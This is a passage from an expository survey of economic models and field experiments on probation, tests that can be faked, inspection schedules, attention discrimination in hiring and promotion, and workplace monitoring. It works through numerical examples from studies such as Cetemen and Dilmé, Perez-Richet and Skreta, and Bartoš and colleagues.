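Cetemen and Dilmé proved that their equilibrium is unique among equilibria in which the employer's action depends only on their current belief, bad workers never imitate, test rates stay bounded, and the range of beliefs divides into a finite number of intervals. Equilibria of other kinds may exist. The definition of equilibrium requires the balanced test at any belief that does not move without news. At other beliefs during probation, the employer's test has to be better than any other test at that moment, but Cetemen and Dilmé did not compare it with every possible plan for the future.

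The rule that a pass leads to hiring and a failure to firing also matters. Suppose the employer could ignore results and set a pass rate above the limit. If bad workers imitated, a pass would prove nothing, so the employer would ignore it and they would gain nothing by imitating. If they did not imitate, a pass would prove quality, so they would gain by imitating. For some parameters, bad workers therefore imitate to some extent in the equilibrium without the rule. Cetemen and Dilmé compare the rule to a probationary appointment that guarantees confirmation after a successful assessment. That is realistic for some public-sector and academic jobs, but many private employers can disregard a good review.

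Two other assumptions matter less. The equilibrium still holds if performing well is also costly for good workers, provided it costs them less than imitation costs bad workers. It also holds if the employer can add errors to the test, because errors cause some random hiring and firing without making imitation less attractive. This result covers only errors the employer chooses to add, whereas most real tests contain errors that nobody can remove.

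### Setting the bar too high on purpose

In Cetemen and Dilmé's model, the employer limits the test so that nobody fakes it. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) found that the best test sometimes must encourage faking by those who deserve to pass. Its main example is vehicle emissions, which some manufacturers have falsified with devices that reduce emissions only during testing. The regulator commits to a test, the manufacturer can secretly alter what goes into the test, and the regulator then approves or rejects the vehicle.

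Suppose vehicles' true scores are spread evenly between −3 and 2, and the regulator wants to approve those at 0 or above. Approval is worth 1 to the manufacturer, and inflating a score by $d$ costs 2$d$/(1 + $d$). If the pass mark were 0, a manufacturer whose vehicle had a true score of −0.5 would pay 0.67 to fake a pass. The regulator should instead set the pass mark at 1. Reaching it from a true score of 0 costs exactly 1, which the manufacturer is just willing to pay, and reaching it from any lower score costs more than approval is worth. The regulator therefore approves only the vehicles with true scores of 0 or above, and all of them.

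Manufacturers with good vehicles bear the burden of faking. Half of these vehicles have true scores below 1, so their manufacturers have to fake, and the average cost over all good vehicles is 0.31, almost a third of the value of approval. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) counts avoiding this burden as an advantage of rules that nobody has a reason to cheat. But Perez-Richet and Skreta proved that, in their model, a regulator who cares only about approving the right vehicles cannot do as well without some faking.

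When faking is cheaper, even a very high pass mark is not enough to prevent it. If the cost is 1.3$d$/(1 + $d$), the regulator sets the mark at 2, the highest possible score, and also approves some bad vehicles that score below it. A vehicle that just misses the true standard has a 13% chance of approval, which is enough to stop its manufacturer from faking a score of 2. If the cost is $d$/(1 + $d$), the regulator also has to reject a fifth of the good vehicles, because guaranteeing approval for a score of 2 would tempt manufacturers of very bad vehicles to fake it. If faking is free, no test gives the regulator any information.

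The regulator can do better if it can find out how much faking goes on. Suppose 40% of a manufacturer's models are good, a good model is worth 1 to the regulator and a bad one −1, and faking is free. The test gives good models an A two thirds of the time and a B one third of the time. It gives bad models a B two times in nine and otherwise a C. Models with a B are then equally likely to be good or bad, so the regulator is willing to approve them. If the manufacturer disguises any bad models as good ones, more of the Bs belong to bad models, and the regulator rejects every model with a B. Faking could get at most 53% of the manufacturer's models approved, the same as without faking. The regulator gets 0.27, compared with 0.40 under perfect information and 0 if it can't detect faking. However, the regulator has to learn what share of bad models the manufacturer disguised, which is probably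 the hardest thing to find out.

In Perez-Richet and Skreta's model, a regulator commits to a one-time test and would gain nothing by also committing to the decision that follows. The employer in Cetemen and Dilmé's model does gain from commitment, because probation lasts long enough for their beliefs to change.

### Scheduled or surprise inspections

An agent can also prepare for a test more easily if it knows the date. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, studied when a regulator should inspect a firm whose quality changes over time. The firm's effort improves its actual quality, so it is not manipulation. Each inspection reveals the current quality to the public, and the firm cares about its reputation.

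Effort today matters to the firm only if its effects last until the next inspection. Suppose the value of today's effort falls by a factor of $e^{-t}$ if the next inspection is $t$ years away, because quality may change before then and the firm discounts the future. Suppose also that the firm makes the effort only if this factor averages at least 0.5. If the firm knows the date of the next inspection, its incentive is weakest just after the last one, so inspections can be at most ln 2 = 0.69 years apart. Later in each gap, the incentive is stronger than necessary. If inspections instead come at random, at a constant average rate of one a year, the factor averages 0.5 at every moment. The regulator then needs 1 inspection a year instead of 1.44.

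The regulator learns less from random inspections, because some come soon after the last one, when it still has a good idea of the firm's quality. If the regulator also values information, for example to direct pupils to better schools, the best policy can combine the two methods. After each inspection, the regulator leaves the firm uninspected for a fixed period. It then inspects some firms immediately and the rest at random times. In the example above, if the period is 0.3 years, the regulator has to inspect 35% of firms as soon as it ends to keep firms' effort up.

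Varas and colleagues found that inspections should follow a schedule when they are cheap and the regulator values information, and should be random when they are expensive or effort is costly to the firm. They note that restaurant hygiene checks in the United States are usually random and aircraft checks follow a fixed schedule, which fits the model but does not test it. The model also assumes that the regulator keeps to the announced plan. Someone who oversees many firms can do this, they argue, by inspecting a fixed share of them in each period, but this would not work for an employer with one worker on probation.

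In Wong's model, a medical board checks a physician less often over time because a physician who has lasted longer has more to lose from dismissal. The employer in Cetemen and Dilmé's model also looks for failures less often over time, but for a different reason: the bad worker's prospects improve, and checking as often as before would lead him to imitate a good worker.

### Attention limits and manipulation limits

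The employer in the hiring example decides without looking when what they might learn isn't worth the attention. Cetemen and Dilmé's employer can also decide without looking, even though a stronger test costs them nothing extra during probation. If the job were worth twice as much to the worker, so that being hired was worth 2 and being fired −2, the balanced test could have rates of only 0.4. Probation would then not be worth its cost at any belief, so the employer would hire or fire on the prior alone. An outsider who saw this could easily think the employer was too busy to look at the available evidence.

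The two limits call for different remedies. Lowering the cost of attention helps the employer in the hiring example. Doubling the capacity of Cetemen and Dilmé's employer from 4 to 8 changes nothing, because that employer never uses more than about 3.2. Anything that made imitation harder would help, such as unannounced repairs on unfamiliar machines. If imitation cost 3.2 instead of 1.6, the balanced test could have rates of 1.6. Harder imitation would not help the employer in the hiring example, whose applicants cannot fake their files.

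Higher stakes for the employer justify more attention, as in the hiring example, but when evidence can be faked, higher stakes for the worker reduce how much the employer can learn. A well-paid job with a lot of responsibility raises the stakes for both, so the employer may have the most reason to test applicants for the jobs where tests are least reliable.

We should be able to tell the two limits apart by what the employer does during probation. An employer with the fixed capacity in Che and Mierendorff's model uses all of it until they stop testing, and sometimes fires good workers who have not yet proved themselves. An employer limited by imitation tests less as probation goes on without news, and waits for proof before deciding. In practice, an employer may face both limits. Cetemen and Dilmé do not penalize the use of attention, and an employer who faced such a penalty might test less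 than the information budget allows.

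## Whom employers look at: hiring and promotion

An employer usually knows something about an applicant before reading the application. The name may suggest an ethnic group, or the covering email may mention a long spell out of work. If the employer expects less of people in either group, that can hurt the applicant both by lowering the employer's initial estimate and by changing how much of the application the employer reads. *Attention Discrimination* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2014) named the second effect and tested for it with fictitious applications to landlords and employers.

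In Bartoš and colleagues' model, the employer knows the average quality of each group, decides how precisely to learn an individual's quality, and accepts anyone whose expected quality is above a threshold. Reading an application is worthwhile only if it might change the decision. When the employer would reject a typical applicant, the only gain from reading comes from finding an exceptionally good one, and such people are rarer in the disfavoured group, whose average is lower. When the employer would accept a typical applicant, the gain comes from finding a bad one, and bad applicants are more common in the disfavoured group. That group therefore gets less attention where employers reject most applicants (a "cherry-picking" market) and more where they accept most (a "lemon-dropping" market).

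The hiring example, in which a good hire is worth 1 and a bad one −1, shows both cases. With λ at 0.5, if 30% of applicants in one group and 20% in another are good, the employer uses 0.25 units of mutual information on each applicant in the first group and 0.14 on each in the second. A good applicant's chance of getting the job is then 70% in the first group and 47% in the second. If the shares are instead 80% and 70%, the employer uses 0.14 units on each applicant in the first group and 0.25 on each in the second. Nearly all good applicants in both groups get the job, but a bad applicant's chance is 53% in the first group and 30% in the second.

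Letting the employer choose how closely to look at each applicant widens the gap between groups. If everyone took the fixed test that is right 88% of the time, the employer would hire anyone who passed, even from the group in which only 20% of applicants are good, so good applicants from both groups would have the same 88% chance of being hired. When the employer chooses how closely to look, the size of the gap depends on λ.

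| λ | Good applicant's chance, group that is 30% good | Good applicant's chance, group that is 20% good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the groups is small when reading takes little effort, because the employer reads every application closely, and it disappears when reading takes so much effort that the employer reads none. At λ = 1, the employer reads applications from the first group and rejects those from the second without reading them.

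It also matters when the employer learns an applicant's group. Suppose the two groups send equal numbers of applications and the employer learns the group only after reading. The employer then treats each application as coming from a pool that is 25% good, and a good applicant from either group has a 60% chance. Learning the group afterwards changes none of these decisions. Bartoš and colleagues prove that late disclosure never hurts the disfavoured group's chances in either kind of market. But it lowers the chances of good applicants from the favoured group, here from 70% to 60%.

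### Names on applications

Between December 2009 and August 2010, Bartoš and colleagues answered 1,800 advertisements for small flats in the Czech Republic, mostly in Prague. Each landlord received one email, from an applicant with a typical majority name (Jiří Hájek), a Roma name (Gejza Horváth) or a Vietnamese name (Phan Quyet Nguyen). Some emails gave no further information. Others linked to a personal web page where the landlord could open five boxes to read about the applicant's occupation, education, age, marital status and smoking habits. Software recorded which boxes the landlord opened.

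In 2012 the researchers sent applications under the same three names to 274 Czech employers with openings in sales, customer service and office work. Each email contained a link to a CV, and they recorded whether the employer opened it. The third experiment, in 2013, covered 745 job openings in Germany and compared German with Turkish names. The link led to a server error message, so the researchers could count how often employers tried again and see whether they wrote back to ask for the CV.

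| Experiment | Response | Majority name | Minority name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech flats | Invited the applicant, given only the name | 78% | 41% |
| Czech flats | Opened the applicant's page | 33% | 41% |
| Czech jobs | Invited the applicant to an interview | 14% | 6% |
| Czech jobs | Opened the CV | 63% | 56% |
| German jobs | Tried to open the CV | 81% | 75% |
| German jobs | Asked the applicant to send the CV again | 31% | 19% |

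Minority applicants did worse than majority applicants in both the Czech housing and job markets, but landlords looked at them more and employers looked at them less. The evidence on CVs is the weakest. Employers opened 47% of CVs with the Vietnamese name but 66% of those with the Roma name, slightly more than for the majority name. The model predicts less attention to the Roma name too, because it received fewer invitations than the majority name. With 274 employers divided among three names, chance could explain a difference of this size, and the gap between the majority name and the two minority names together was not statistically significant.

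The German results are stronger. Employers tried to open the majority applicant's CV 2.8 times on average and the minority applicant's 2.1 times. The gap was proportionally largest for writing an email, which takes the most effort. This fits the first rows of the λ table above, where a higher cost of attention widens the gap. Reflex is also an unlikely explanation, because someone who writes to ask for a CV has had time to think. Mentioning a long job search had a similar effect. When the applicant said they had been looking for work for a year and a half, the share of employers who tried to open the CV fell from 83% to 73%, and the share who asked for it again fell from 27% to 18%.

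The reversal between housing and jobs is the main support for the model, but it rests on comparing two markets that differ in many ways besides how selective they are. Bartoš and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that landlords were just curious about unfamiliar people. Occupation was the one box that landlords opened more often for minority applicants by a statistically significant margin, and it bears directly on whether someone can pay the rent. Landlords also used what they learned. When the email itself mentioned a steady job and a college degree, invitations to minority applicants rose by 15 percentage points, while those to majority applicants did not change.

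The housing results fit a third case in the model better than a pure lemon-dropping market. In this case, the groups lie on opposite sides of the threshold, and the disfavoured group is closer to it, so that group gets more attention and benefits from it. Only 41% of landlords invited a minority applicant based on the name alone, which suggests that the typical minority applicant was just below the threshold and the typical majority applicant well above it. Adding a link to a personal page raised invitations to minority applicants from 41% to 49%. Invitations to majority applicants fell from 78% to 72%, which was not a statistically significant change, and the gap shrank from 37 points to 23. The journal version, Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2016), also reports that minority names reduced employers' effort and increased landlords' effort.

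*Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) reports an earlier experiment in which fictitious CVs were sent to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with African American names, and a better CV raised callbacks more for the white-sounding names. Attention discrimination could explain this pattern. In the hiring example with λ at 0.5, being good instead of bad raises an applicant's chance by 66 percentage points in the group that is 30% good and by 45 points in the group that is 20% good. Bertrand and Mullainathan did not observe how much of each CV the employers read, but Bartoš and colleagues did in their later study.

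### When expectations affect skills

If good qualifications bring a smaller reward to one group, its members have less reason to acquire them. Older theories of discrimination treat this problem separately from the employer's lack of information, as Onuchic (2023) explains in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*. Edmund Phelps's 1972 model takes as given both people's abilities and the quality of the evidence about them. Suppose two groups have the same average ability and the same variance of 1, but the noise in a test has a variance of 1 for the first group and 3 for the second. If someone scores 2 points above average, the employer estimates their ability at 1 point above average if they belong to the first group and half a point above if they belong to the second. Low scores also count for less in the second group, so if pay equals estimated ability, the two groups earn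 the same on average.

Kenneth Arrow's theory is about self-fulfilling beliefs, and Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury gave it a well-known form in 1993. In their model, employers interpret a noisy test result based on what they expect from the worker's group. If they expect few members of the group to have trained, even a good result may not get someone a skilled job, so few members train. Two identical groups can therefore end up with different levels of skill that match what employers expected of each.

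In *Equilibrium Screening and Categorical Inequality*, Fosgerau, Sethi and Weibull (2023) model a screener who decides how carefully to examine each candidate and candidates who decide how much to invest in skills. Here too, there are typically several equilibria, and identical people from different groups can be treated differently.

In the hiring example, suppose a job is worth 1 to a worker, and the cost of becoming qualified is spread evenly between 0 and 1 within each group. Workers qualify if doing so raises their chance of getting the job by more than it costs them. With λ at 0.5, suppose the employer expects 68% of a group to be qualified. A qualified applicant then has a 95% chance of getting the job and an unqualified one a 27% chance. Qualifying raises the chance by 68 points, so 68% of the group qualify. But if the employer expects nobody in a group to be qualified, they reject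 all its applications unread, and nobody in it has a reason to qualify. Both outcomes are equilibria. If the employer revises their expectations gradually, they end up at 68% from any starting point above about 14%, and at zero from any point below.

Workers in the first group can exploit the employer's inattention, since those who stay unqualified still get the job more than a quarter of the time. The employer never opens the files of workers in the second group, so they have nothing to exploit. They are discouraged because the employer would not read evidence in their favour. They have no hidden information to protect and do not manipulate evidence.

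Fosgerau and colleagues find that a quota for a disadvantaged group can increase both screening and investment in skills by making the least active equilibrium unstable. In the example, suppose the employer must hire at least 10% of applicants from the second group. If nobody in the group is qualified, the employer fills the quota at random. But because the employer has to hire someone, it is worth looking for the best candidate, so a rare qualified applicant would have an 86% chance of getting the job. About three quarters of the group would then find it worth qualifying. Once a fifth of the group are qualified, the employer hires more than 10% by choice, and the qualified share settles at 68% without the quota's help.

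A larger quota can do harm by weakening the incentive to qualify. If the employer had to hire 90% of the group, an unqualified applicant would have an 89% chance of being hired, and only 11% of the group would choose to qualify. Coate and Loury warned of this effect and called such equilibria patronising.

### Two candidates for one promotion

In these examples, the employer judges each group separately and gains nothing from treating one badly. Promotions are different, because candidates compete for the same place. *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* (Echenique and Li, 2022) studies an employer who has to promote one of two equally able workers, Michael and Wendy. Each worker chooses high or low effort and then performs well or badly. Promotion is worth 1 to the worker. The employer gets 1 if the promoted worker performed well and 0 otherwise, and can't see effort or performance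 without paying attention.

In the numerical example, the probability of good performance is 0.8 with high effort and 0.6 with low effort, and λ is 0.3. If the employer expects Michael to work hard and Wendy not to, the logit formula gives these chances.

| Comparison | How often it happens | Michael's chance of promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Michael performed better | 0.32 | 0.988 |
| They performed equally well | 0.56 | 0.744 |
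| Wendy performed better | 0.12 | 0.094 |

Since Michael is the safer choice, the employer promotes him unless there is reason to think Wendy has done better. The employer devotes little attention to distinguishing a tie from a win for Michael. When the two perform equally well, which happens more than half the time, Wendy gets the promotion only about one time in four.

This gives Michael more reason to work than Wendy. When Michael performs well, good performance by Wendy turns a loss into a tie and raises her chance of promotion by 0.244. When Michael performs badly, good performance by Wendy turns a tie into a win and raises her chance by 0.650. Michael performs well 80% of the time, so her average gain from performing well is 0.8 × 0.244 + 0.2 × 0.650 = 0.325. High effort makes good performance 20 percentage points more likely, so it raises her chance of promotion by about 0.065.

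For Michael, good performance matters most when Wendy has performed well too, because it turns a loss into a tie that he will probably win. Wendy performs well 60% of the time, so his average gain from performing well is 0.6 × 0.650 + 0.4 × 0.244 = 0.488, and effort is worth 0.098 to him. (Echenique and Li print 0.081 as Wendy's gain from effort, but their formula gives 0.065.) If effort costs each of them 0.07, Michael works hard and Wendy does not, as the employer expected. The expectation is self-fulfilling because it shapes the employer's attention, which in turn shapes how hard each of them works.

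### When unequal treatment pays

With these numbers, the employer would do better by treating the two equally. If the employer expects both to work hard, each gains 0.093 from effort, so both do. The employer's payoff after the cost of attention is then 0.90, compared with 0.85 when only Michael works hard.

The ranking changes when attention is too costly for the employer to motivate both. Suppose the chance of good performance is 0.75 with high effort and 0.70 with low effort, and effort costs 0.02.

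| λ | Possible equilibria | Best for the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.39 | Both work hard | Both work hard |
| 0.39 to 0.455 | Both work hard, or only one does | Both work hard |
| 0.455 to 0.49 | Neither works hard, or only one does | Only one works hard |
| Above 0.49 | Neither works hard | Neither works hard |

At λ = 0.47, the employer's payoff is 0.817 if only Michael works hard and 0.795 if neither candidate does. Michael's effort raises the expected performance of whoever is promoted from 0.865 to 0.882. It also gives the employer a default choice, which lowers the attention cost of comparing the candidates from 0.070 to 0.065. In the journal version, Echenique and Li (2025) describe the conditions for this result as intermediate attention costs, low investment costs and a high chance that investment succeeds.

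In Coate and Loury's version of Arrow's theory, employers and workers would all gain by moving from the equilibrium in which a group does not invest to the better one. Echenique and Li's employer, however, can prefer unequal treatment, and so can Michael. At λ = 0.47, his payoff after the cost of effort is 0.50 if neither he nor Wendy works hard and 0.56 if only he does, while hers falls from 0.50 to 0.42. Their model also explains the difference in the quality of information, which Phelps took as given, because the employer chooses that quality. The unequal treatment depends on the workers competing for a single place. If the employer dealt with each worker separately, the best arrangement would generally be the same for both.

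Making attention easier can create unequal treatment as well as remove it. If λ falls from 0.50 to 0.47, an employer who had treated the two candidates alike may start to favour one of them. If it falls further to 0.45, the best arrangement for the employer is for both to work hard. Echenique and Li connect this with the mixed results of training programmes that tell managers to slow down and think before they assess people. This may explain those results, but nobody appears to have measured λ before and after such a programme, and the training may not change how managers use their attention.

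Echenique and Li prove that a quota giving both candidates the same overall chance of promotion removes every unequal equilibrium, keeps the equal ones and creates no new ones. Suppose the employer at λ = 0.47 still expects only Michael to work. The quota then makes them promote Wendy in slightly more than half of ties. Effort is now worth 0.0193 to Michael and 0.0201 to Wendy, and the cost of effort is 0.02, so Michael would stop working and Wendy would start. The unequal arrangement is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and in the one that remains neither works hard. Wendy is better off than before, while Michael and the employer are worse off. At λ = 0.42, the same quota would leave both candidates working hard, which is better for Wendy and the employer.

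Whether discrimination is profitable depends heavily on the assumed cost of attention. Under the entropy cost, an employer needs less attention to compare two candidates when it already has a good idea of who is ahead. Echenique and Li also tried the cost proposed by Denti and colleagues, which does not depend on what the employer expects. If its fixed reference belief treats the two workers alike, no unequal equilibrium exists. With a fixed cost for learning one worker's performance, unequal treatment was sometimes an equilibrium but never the most profitable one. A different cost function that does depend on expectations gave results similar to the entropy cost. Since the entropy cost did poorly in laboratory tests, it seems safer to conclude that unequal equilibria exist than that employers profit from them.

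In an extension with two kinds of task, if attention costs are intermediate and the tasks are similar enough in value, there is an equilibrium in which Michael acquires the skill for one task and Wendy the skill for the other, and the employer favours each worker for the task they have learned. This can again be the most profitable outcome for the employer, and Echenique and Li offer it as an account of how jobs become typically male or female. Each worker still has reason to learn one skill, but little reason to learn the other's.

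### After hiring and in recessions

Employers keep learning about workers after hiring them, which economists call employer learning. Steffen Habermalz applied rational inattention to the subject in 2014. The earlier estimation formula shows why inattention matters here. Suppose an employer sets each worker's wage equal to their estimated ability, and expects people from one group to be 1 point less able than people from another. If the variance of ability is 1 in both groups and λ = 0.5, both get an attention weight of 0.75, as in the earlier example. Two equally able workers from different groups then get estimates, and therefore wages, 0.25 apart.

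With fixed noise, more years of results would gradually remove this gap. If the noise also has a variance of 1, the gap is 1/2 after one year, 1/3 after two and 1/4 after three. The inattentive employer stops looking after the first year, so if abilities do not change, the gap of 0.25 lasts for the whole career.

Recessions can widen the hiring gap between groups if, as Acharya and Wee argued, a bad hire then costs a firm more. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the loss from a bad hire rises from 1 to 2. In the group that is 30% good, a good applicant's chance of getting the job falls from 70% to 64%. In the group that is 20% good, it falls from 47% to 39%, which is twice as large a drop in proportional terms. Recessions also leave more applicants with long spells of unemployment. German employers opened fewer CVs from such applicants, although employers may hold unemployment against people less when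 it is common.

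## Evidence that agents respond to what is watched

Bartoš and colleagues recorded which applications employers opened, but their applicants were fictitious and could not react. Most of the models described so far depend on real people applying, faking or reducing their effort based on what they expect the principal to notice.

Better work under closer supervision shows only that workers respond to monitoring. A study shows that workers exploit an employer's inattention only if it finds them gaining from something the employer doesn't check. To show that the inattention is rational, it must also find that the employer chooses what to check by weighing the effort of checking against the stakes. Most field experiments set the employer's attention by design, so they are a good way to learn how workers respond but provide little evidence about why employers check some things and not others.

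### Audits at a call centre

*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) tested the assumption that employees are "rational cheaters" who shirk whenever it benefits them. The experiment took place at a firm whose employees phoned people to ask for donations. Their pay rose with the number of people who agreed, so they could gain by reporting agreements that never happened. The firm audited them by phoning back some of the people reported as agreeing, and it varied how often it did this for the experiment.

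A significant fraction of the workers cheated more when audits became rarer, as the assumption predicts, but a substantial proportion did not respond to the audit rate at all. Workers who thought the employer generally treated them badly were more likely to take advantage of the rarer audits.

The audit game described earlier has no unresponsive workers. Every repairer will fake logs if the employer checks fewer than a quarter of them. Suppose instead that 60% of repairers would never fake one. The employer still has no reason to check unless at least one log in ten is fake, so in equilibrium the other 40% fake a quarter of their logs, which keeps the total at one in ten. Total faking falls only if more than 90% of repairers are honest, and the employer then stops checking altogether.

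A false report of a donation is manipulation in the strict sense, so this is good evidence that some workers exploit gaps in checking. It doesn't show whether the firm had chosen its usual audit rate sensibly. The evidence that treatment matters is weaker than the evidence on audits, because the firm varied the audits but not how well it treated workers.

### Pricing for buyers who find quality hard to read

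A buyer who cannot easily judge a product is in a similar position to an employer with a pile of files to review. *Strategic pricing with rational inattention to quality* (Martin, 2017) showed that there is an equilibrium in which sellers of good products charge a high price and sellers of poor ones sometimes do too. David Almog and Daniel Martin then tested a game of this kind with 238 people in a Hamburg laboratory.

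In their game, a product is equally likely to be good, worth 100 points to the buyer, or poor, worth 50. Each point is a 1% chance of winning €20. Good products always have a price of 50, and the seller of a poor product chooses how often to price it at 50 instead of 25. The buyer sees the price and can find out the value by adding 20 numbers within two minutes. A buyer who rejects the offer gets 12.5 points. The two groups of players differed only in what the seller got after a rejection, which was 0 points in one group and 20 in the other.

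| | Seller gets 0 after a rejection | Seller gets 20 after a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Poor products with the high price | 44% | 55% |
| Buyers' average estimate of that share | 51% | 62% |
| Good products that buyers rejected at the high price | 23% | 18% |
| Poor products that buyers accepted at the high price | 18% | 14% |
| Share of good products among high-priced offers that buyers accepted | 91% | 92% |
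| Share of good products among high-priced offers that buyers rejected | 42% | 29% |

Sellers with less to lose from a rejection more often charged high prices for poor products. Buyers expected this and made fewer mistakes, although their own payoffs had not changed. Attention was worth more to them because a high price was now a weaker sign of quality. A buyer who accepted every high-priced offer would lose 12.5 points on each poor product, so knowing the value for certain was worth 4.4 points per high-priced offer when sellers had less to lose, compared with 3.8 when they had more to lose.

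The evidence for the change in mistakes is moderate. The fall in wrongly accepted poor products was not statistically significant on its own. When both types of mistake were combined, with controls for arithmetic skill and for having a friend in the session, the mistake rate was 4.7 percentage points lower in the second group of buyers. This difference was significant only at the 10% level after allowing for repeated choices by the same person. Some of the buyers' insight came from experience, since they saw more high prices as the game went on.

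The buyers in Hamburg rejected fewer good products when poor ones became more common, and they were better informed whether they accepted or rejected a product. This is contrary to the entropy cost, under which anyone who investigates at all ends up equally sure whatever the prior, so an employer rejects more good applicants when the pool gets worse. The buyers' choices fit a cost of the kind proposed by Denti and colleagues, where the effort of reading does not depend on what the reader expects to find. That supports using such a cost when a principal is trying to detect misbehaviour. However, in Dean and Neligh's single-person tests, confidence hardly changed with the prior.

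Buyers also rejected too many high-priced offers. Accepting one is profitable on average if the product has more than a 25% chance of being good, and even the offers they rejected were good 42% or 29% of the time. Almog and Martin explain this by a dislike of unfair deals, which they set at a loss of 50 points for buying a poor product at the high price. With this loss included, the buyers' choices are consistent with making the best use of what they knew. But Almog and Martin derived the size of the loss from the same choices it is meant to explain, so the evidence that buyers chose well is weaker than the evidence that they were more attentive.

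The sellers were not very good at exploiting inattention. In the first group, a seller who priced a poor product at 50 made a sale 18% of the time, earning about 9 points on average, compared with about 23 for an honest price. Sellers still chose the high price 44% of the time. In the second group, the two prices earned about the same. Each seller chose a strategy once, before seeing any buyer's decision, and many seem to have underestimated how carefully buyers would look.

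Spurlino found much less strategic reasoning in a game where both players had to work to learn whether a deal was good. Players almost entirely ignored how much their opponent was likely to know, though they responded sensibly when given correct beliefs about it. The two results are compatible because a buyer in Hamburg only had to recognize that sellers with a better fallback would take more risks, which is easier than predicting how hard a stranger will think.

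### Which staff the manager talks to

Employees notice whom their manager attends to as well as how much. Wu and Liu (2021), in *Managerial Attention, Employee Attrition, and Productivity*, studied this in 157 stores of a Chinese spa chain from April to September 2019. About 13% of workers left each month. In two groups of stores, middle managers received a weekly list of about a quarter of the staff and had to talk privately with each person on it for 15 to 20 minutes. The conversations were meant to offer care and support, and the training stressed that they were not performance checks.

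In one group of stores, the lists named the workers whose answers to the previous week's staff survey showed the lowest mood. In a second group, a random number generator picked the names. Managers did not know how the names were chosen, and workers did not know the lists existed. A third group of stores carried on as before. Managers completed 22,822 conversations, over 99% of those assigned, and their number and quality were similar in the first two groups.

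| Compared with stores that had no lists | Random lists | Lists of unhappy workers |
|---|---|---|
| Workers leaving each month | 1.61 points lower | 0.81 points lower (not significant) |
| Store revenue | 6.6% higher | No effect |
| Workers' rating of their manager | 0.22 standard deviations higher | 0.14 higher |
| Job satisfaction | 0.10 standard deviations higher | 0.19 higher |
| Stress and mental health | No effect | Better by 0.11 and 0.13 standard deviations |

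Departures fell by 12.3% of the usual rate with random lists, or 13.9% when Wu and Liu also compared each store with its own past. With lists of unhappy workers, the falls were 6.2% and 7.9%. Only the effect of random lists was statistically significant, but that does not establish that the two effects differ. The evidence that random conversations work better than none is therefore stronger than the evidence that they work better than targeted ones. The revenue result is also hard to explain. Wu and Liu attribute it to lower turnover costs, but these should raise profit more than revenue, and neither customer numbers nor sales per worker changed.

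Their explanation for the advantage of random lists is that workers infer the manager's motives from whom the manager chooses. In their example, 30% of managers are caring and talk to workers at random. The others care only about results and talk only to the 20% of workers with the most room to improve. A worker in that 20% is five times as likely to be picked by a results-minded manager as by a caring one, so after a conversation the worker should lower their estimate of the probability that the manager cares from 30% to 8%. A worker outside that 20% who is picked should be certain that the manager cares.

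The survey that Wu and Liu ran seven months after the trial gives this some support. They asked 4,031 people why a manager might talk to them. When the question described a random conversation, 55% said the manager genuinely cared, compared with 47% when it described a conversation that came when they were "down or unproductive". Respondents also rated a manager who cared about them at 3.89 out of 5 and one who cared about the team's productivity at 3.47. But they were judging imagined managers, and the 8-percentage-point gap is small.

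In this account, unlike in most of the models, the worker learns about the manager. Halac and Prat's model is similar, since workers infer from past recognition whether the manager is still attentive. The trial found no exploitation, but workers had little to exploit because managers were not gathering evidence for a decision. It also found no sign that workers felt watched, as their attendance, sales and share of returning customers did not change. The managers could not have chosen rationally where to direct their attention, because a list determined it.

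### More visits to the production line

*Money or Monitoring* (Cai, Luo and Wang, 2025) studies attention as checking on workers. The experiments took place at a Chinese electric-car maker that was losing about a quarter of new hires within ten days. Its production line is made up of small stations of about three workers. Supervisors and other staff already visited each station about 11 times a week, for about five minutes at a time. In one experiment, covering 79 stations, an independent team made extra visits to a randomly chosen subset. In another, with 328 job applicants, some received a bonus worth about 16% of three months' pay, either promised before they accepted the job or given as a surprise a month into it.

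New workers who received more visits got better evaluations from their team managers and more performance bonuses, but they did not work longer hours and were significantly more likely to quit. Workers who received the cash bonuses worked longer hours and stayed longer, but did not perform significantly better. Neither the visits nor the cash bonuses changed the other's effects. Cai and colleagues calculated that the cash bonuses were worth their cost and the extra visits were not, mainly because the firm had to recruit and train replacements for the workers who left.

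Better evaluations don't necessarily mean better work. The plants' bonus system uses records from monitoring visits, so workers who are visited more often have more chances to be recorded doing well or badly. Workers could also have performed better only while being watched. The team managers' monthly evaluations are less affected by the first problem, because a separate team made the extra visits, but they are no less affected by the second.

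Little money was directly at stake, since new hires earned an hourly wage and performance bonuses made up less than 1% of their pay. Workers who stayed beyond the first few months moved to a permanent contract with a monthly salary and performance bonuses, so a good early record might still have mattered to them, as in the career-concerns models. Cai and colleagues did not separate this motive from the wish to avoid criticism.

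Cai and colleagues found that the quality of the remaining workers changed very little under closer checking, so there was little sign that the employer benefited by losing its weakest workers. In Cetemen and Dilmé's model, a test that looks for failures separates bad workers from good ones because only the bad ones fail it. The extra visits, by contrast, seem to have been unpleasant for good and bad workers alike.

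### Teachers and the measure that counts for tenure

Workers respond more when their jobs depend on the evidence about their work. Cetemen and Dilmé cite a study in which Italian bank employees took more days off once they were protected against dismissal, and another in which probationary teachers took fewer when their schools could dismiss them more freely. They also cite evidence that schools' accountability rules led to cheating on standardised tests. In these cases, the stakes or the rules changed rather than the amount of checking.

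New York City's reform of teacher tenure led evaluators to give more weight to value-added, an estimate of how much a teacher raises pupils' test scores. In *Performance Screens for School Improvement*, Loeb, Miller and Wyckoff (2015) found that many fewer teachers received tenure after the reform, and that those who did not typically had their probation extended.

In *Screening with Multitasking*, Dinerstein and Opper (2023) found that when value-added counted towards tenure, teachers raised their value-added and reduced the output that did not count. The increase in value-added was largest among teachers who were also better at improving unmeasured outcomes, which made those teachers more likely to get tenure.

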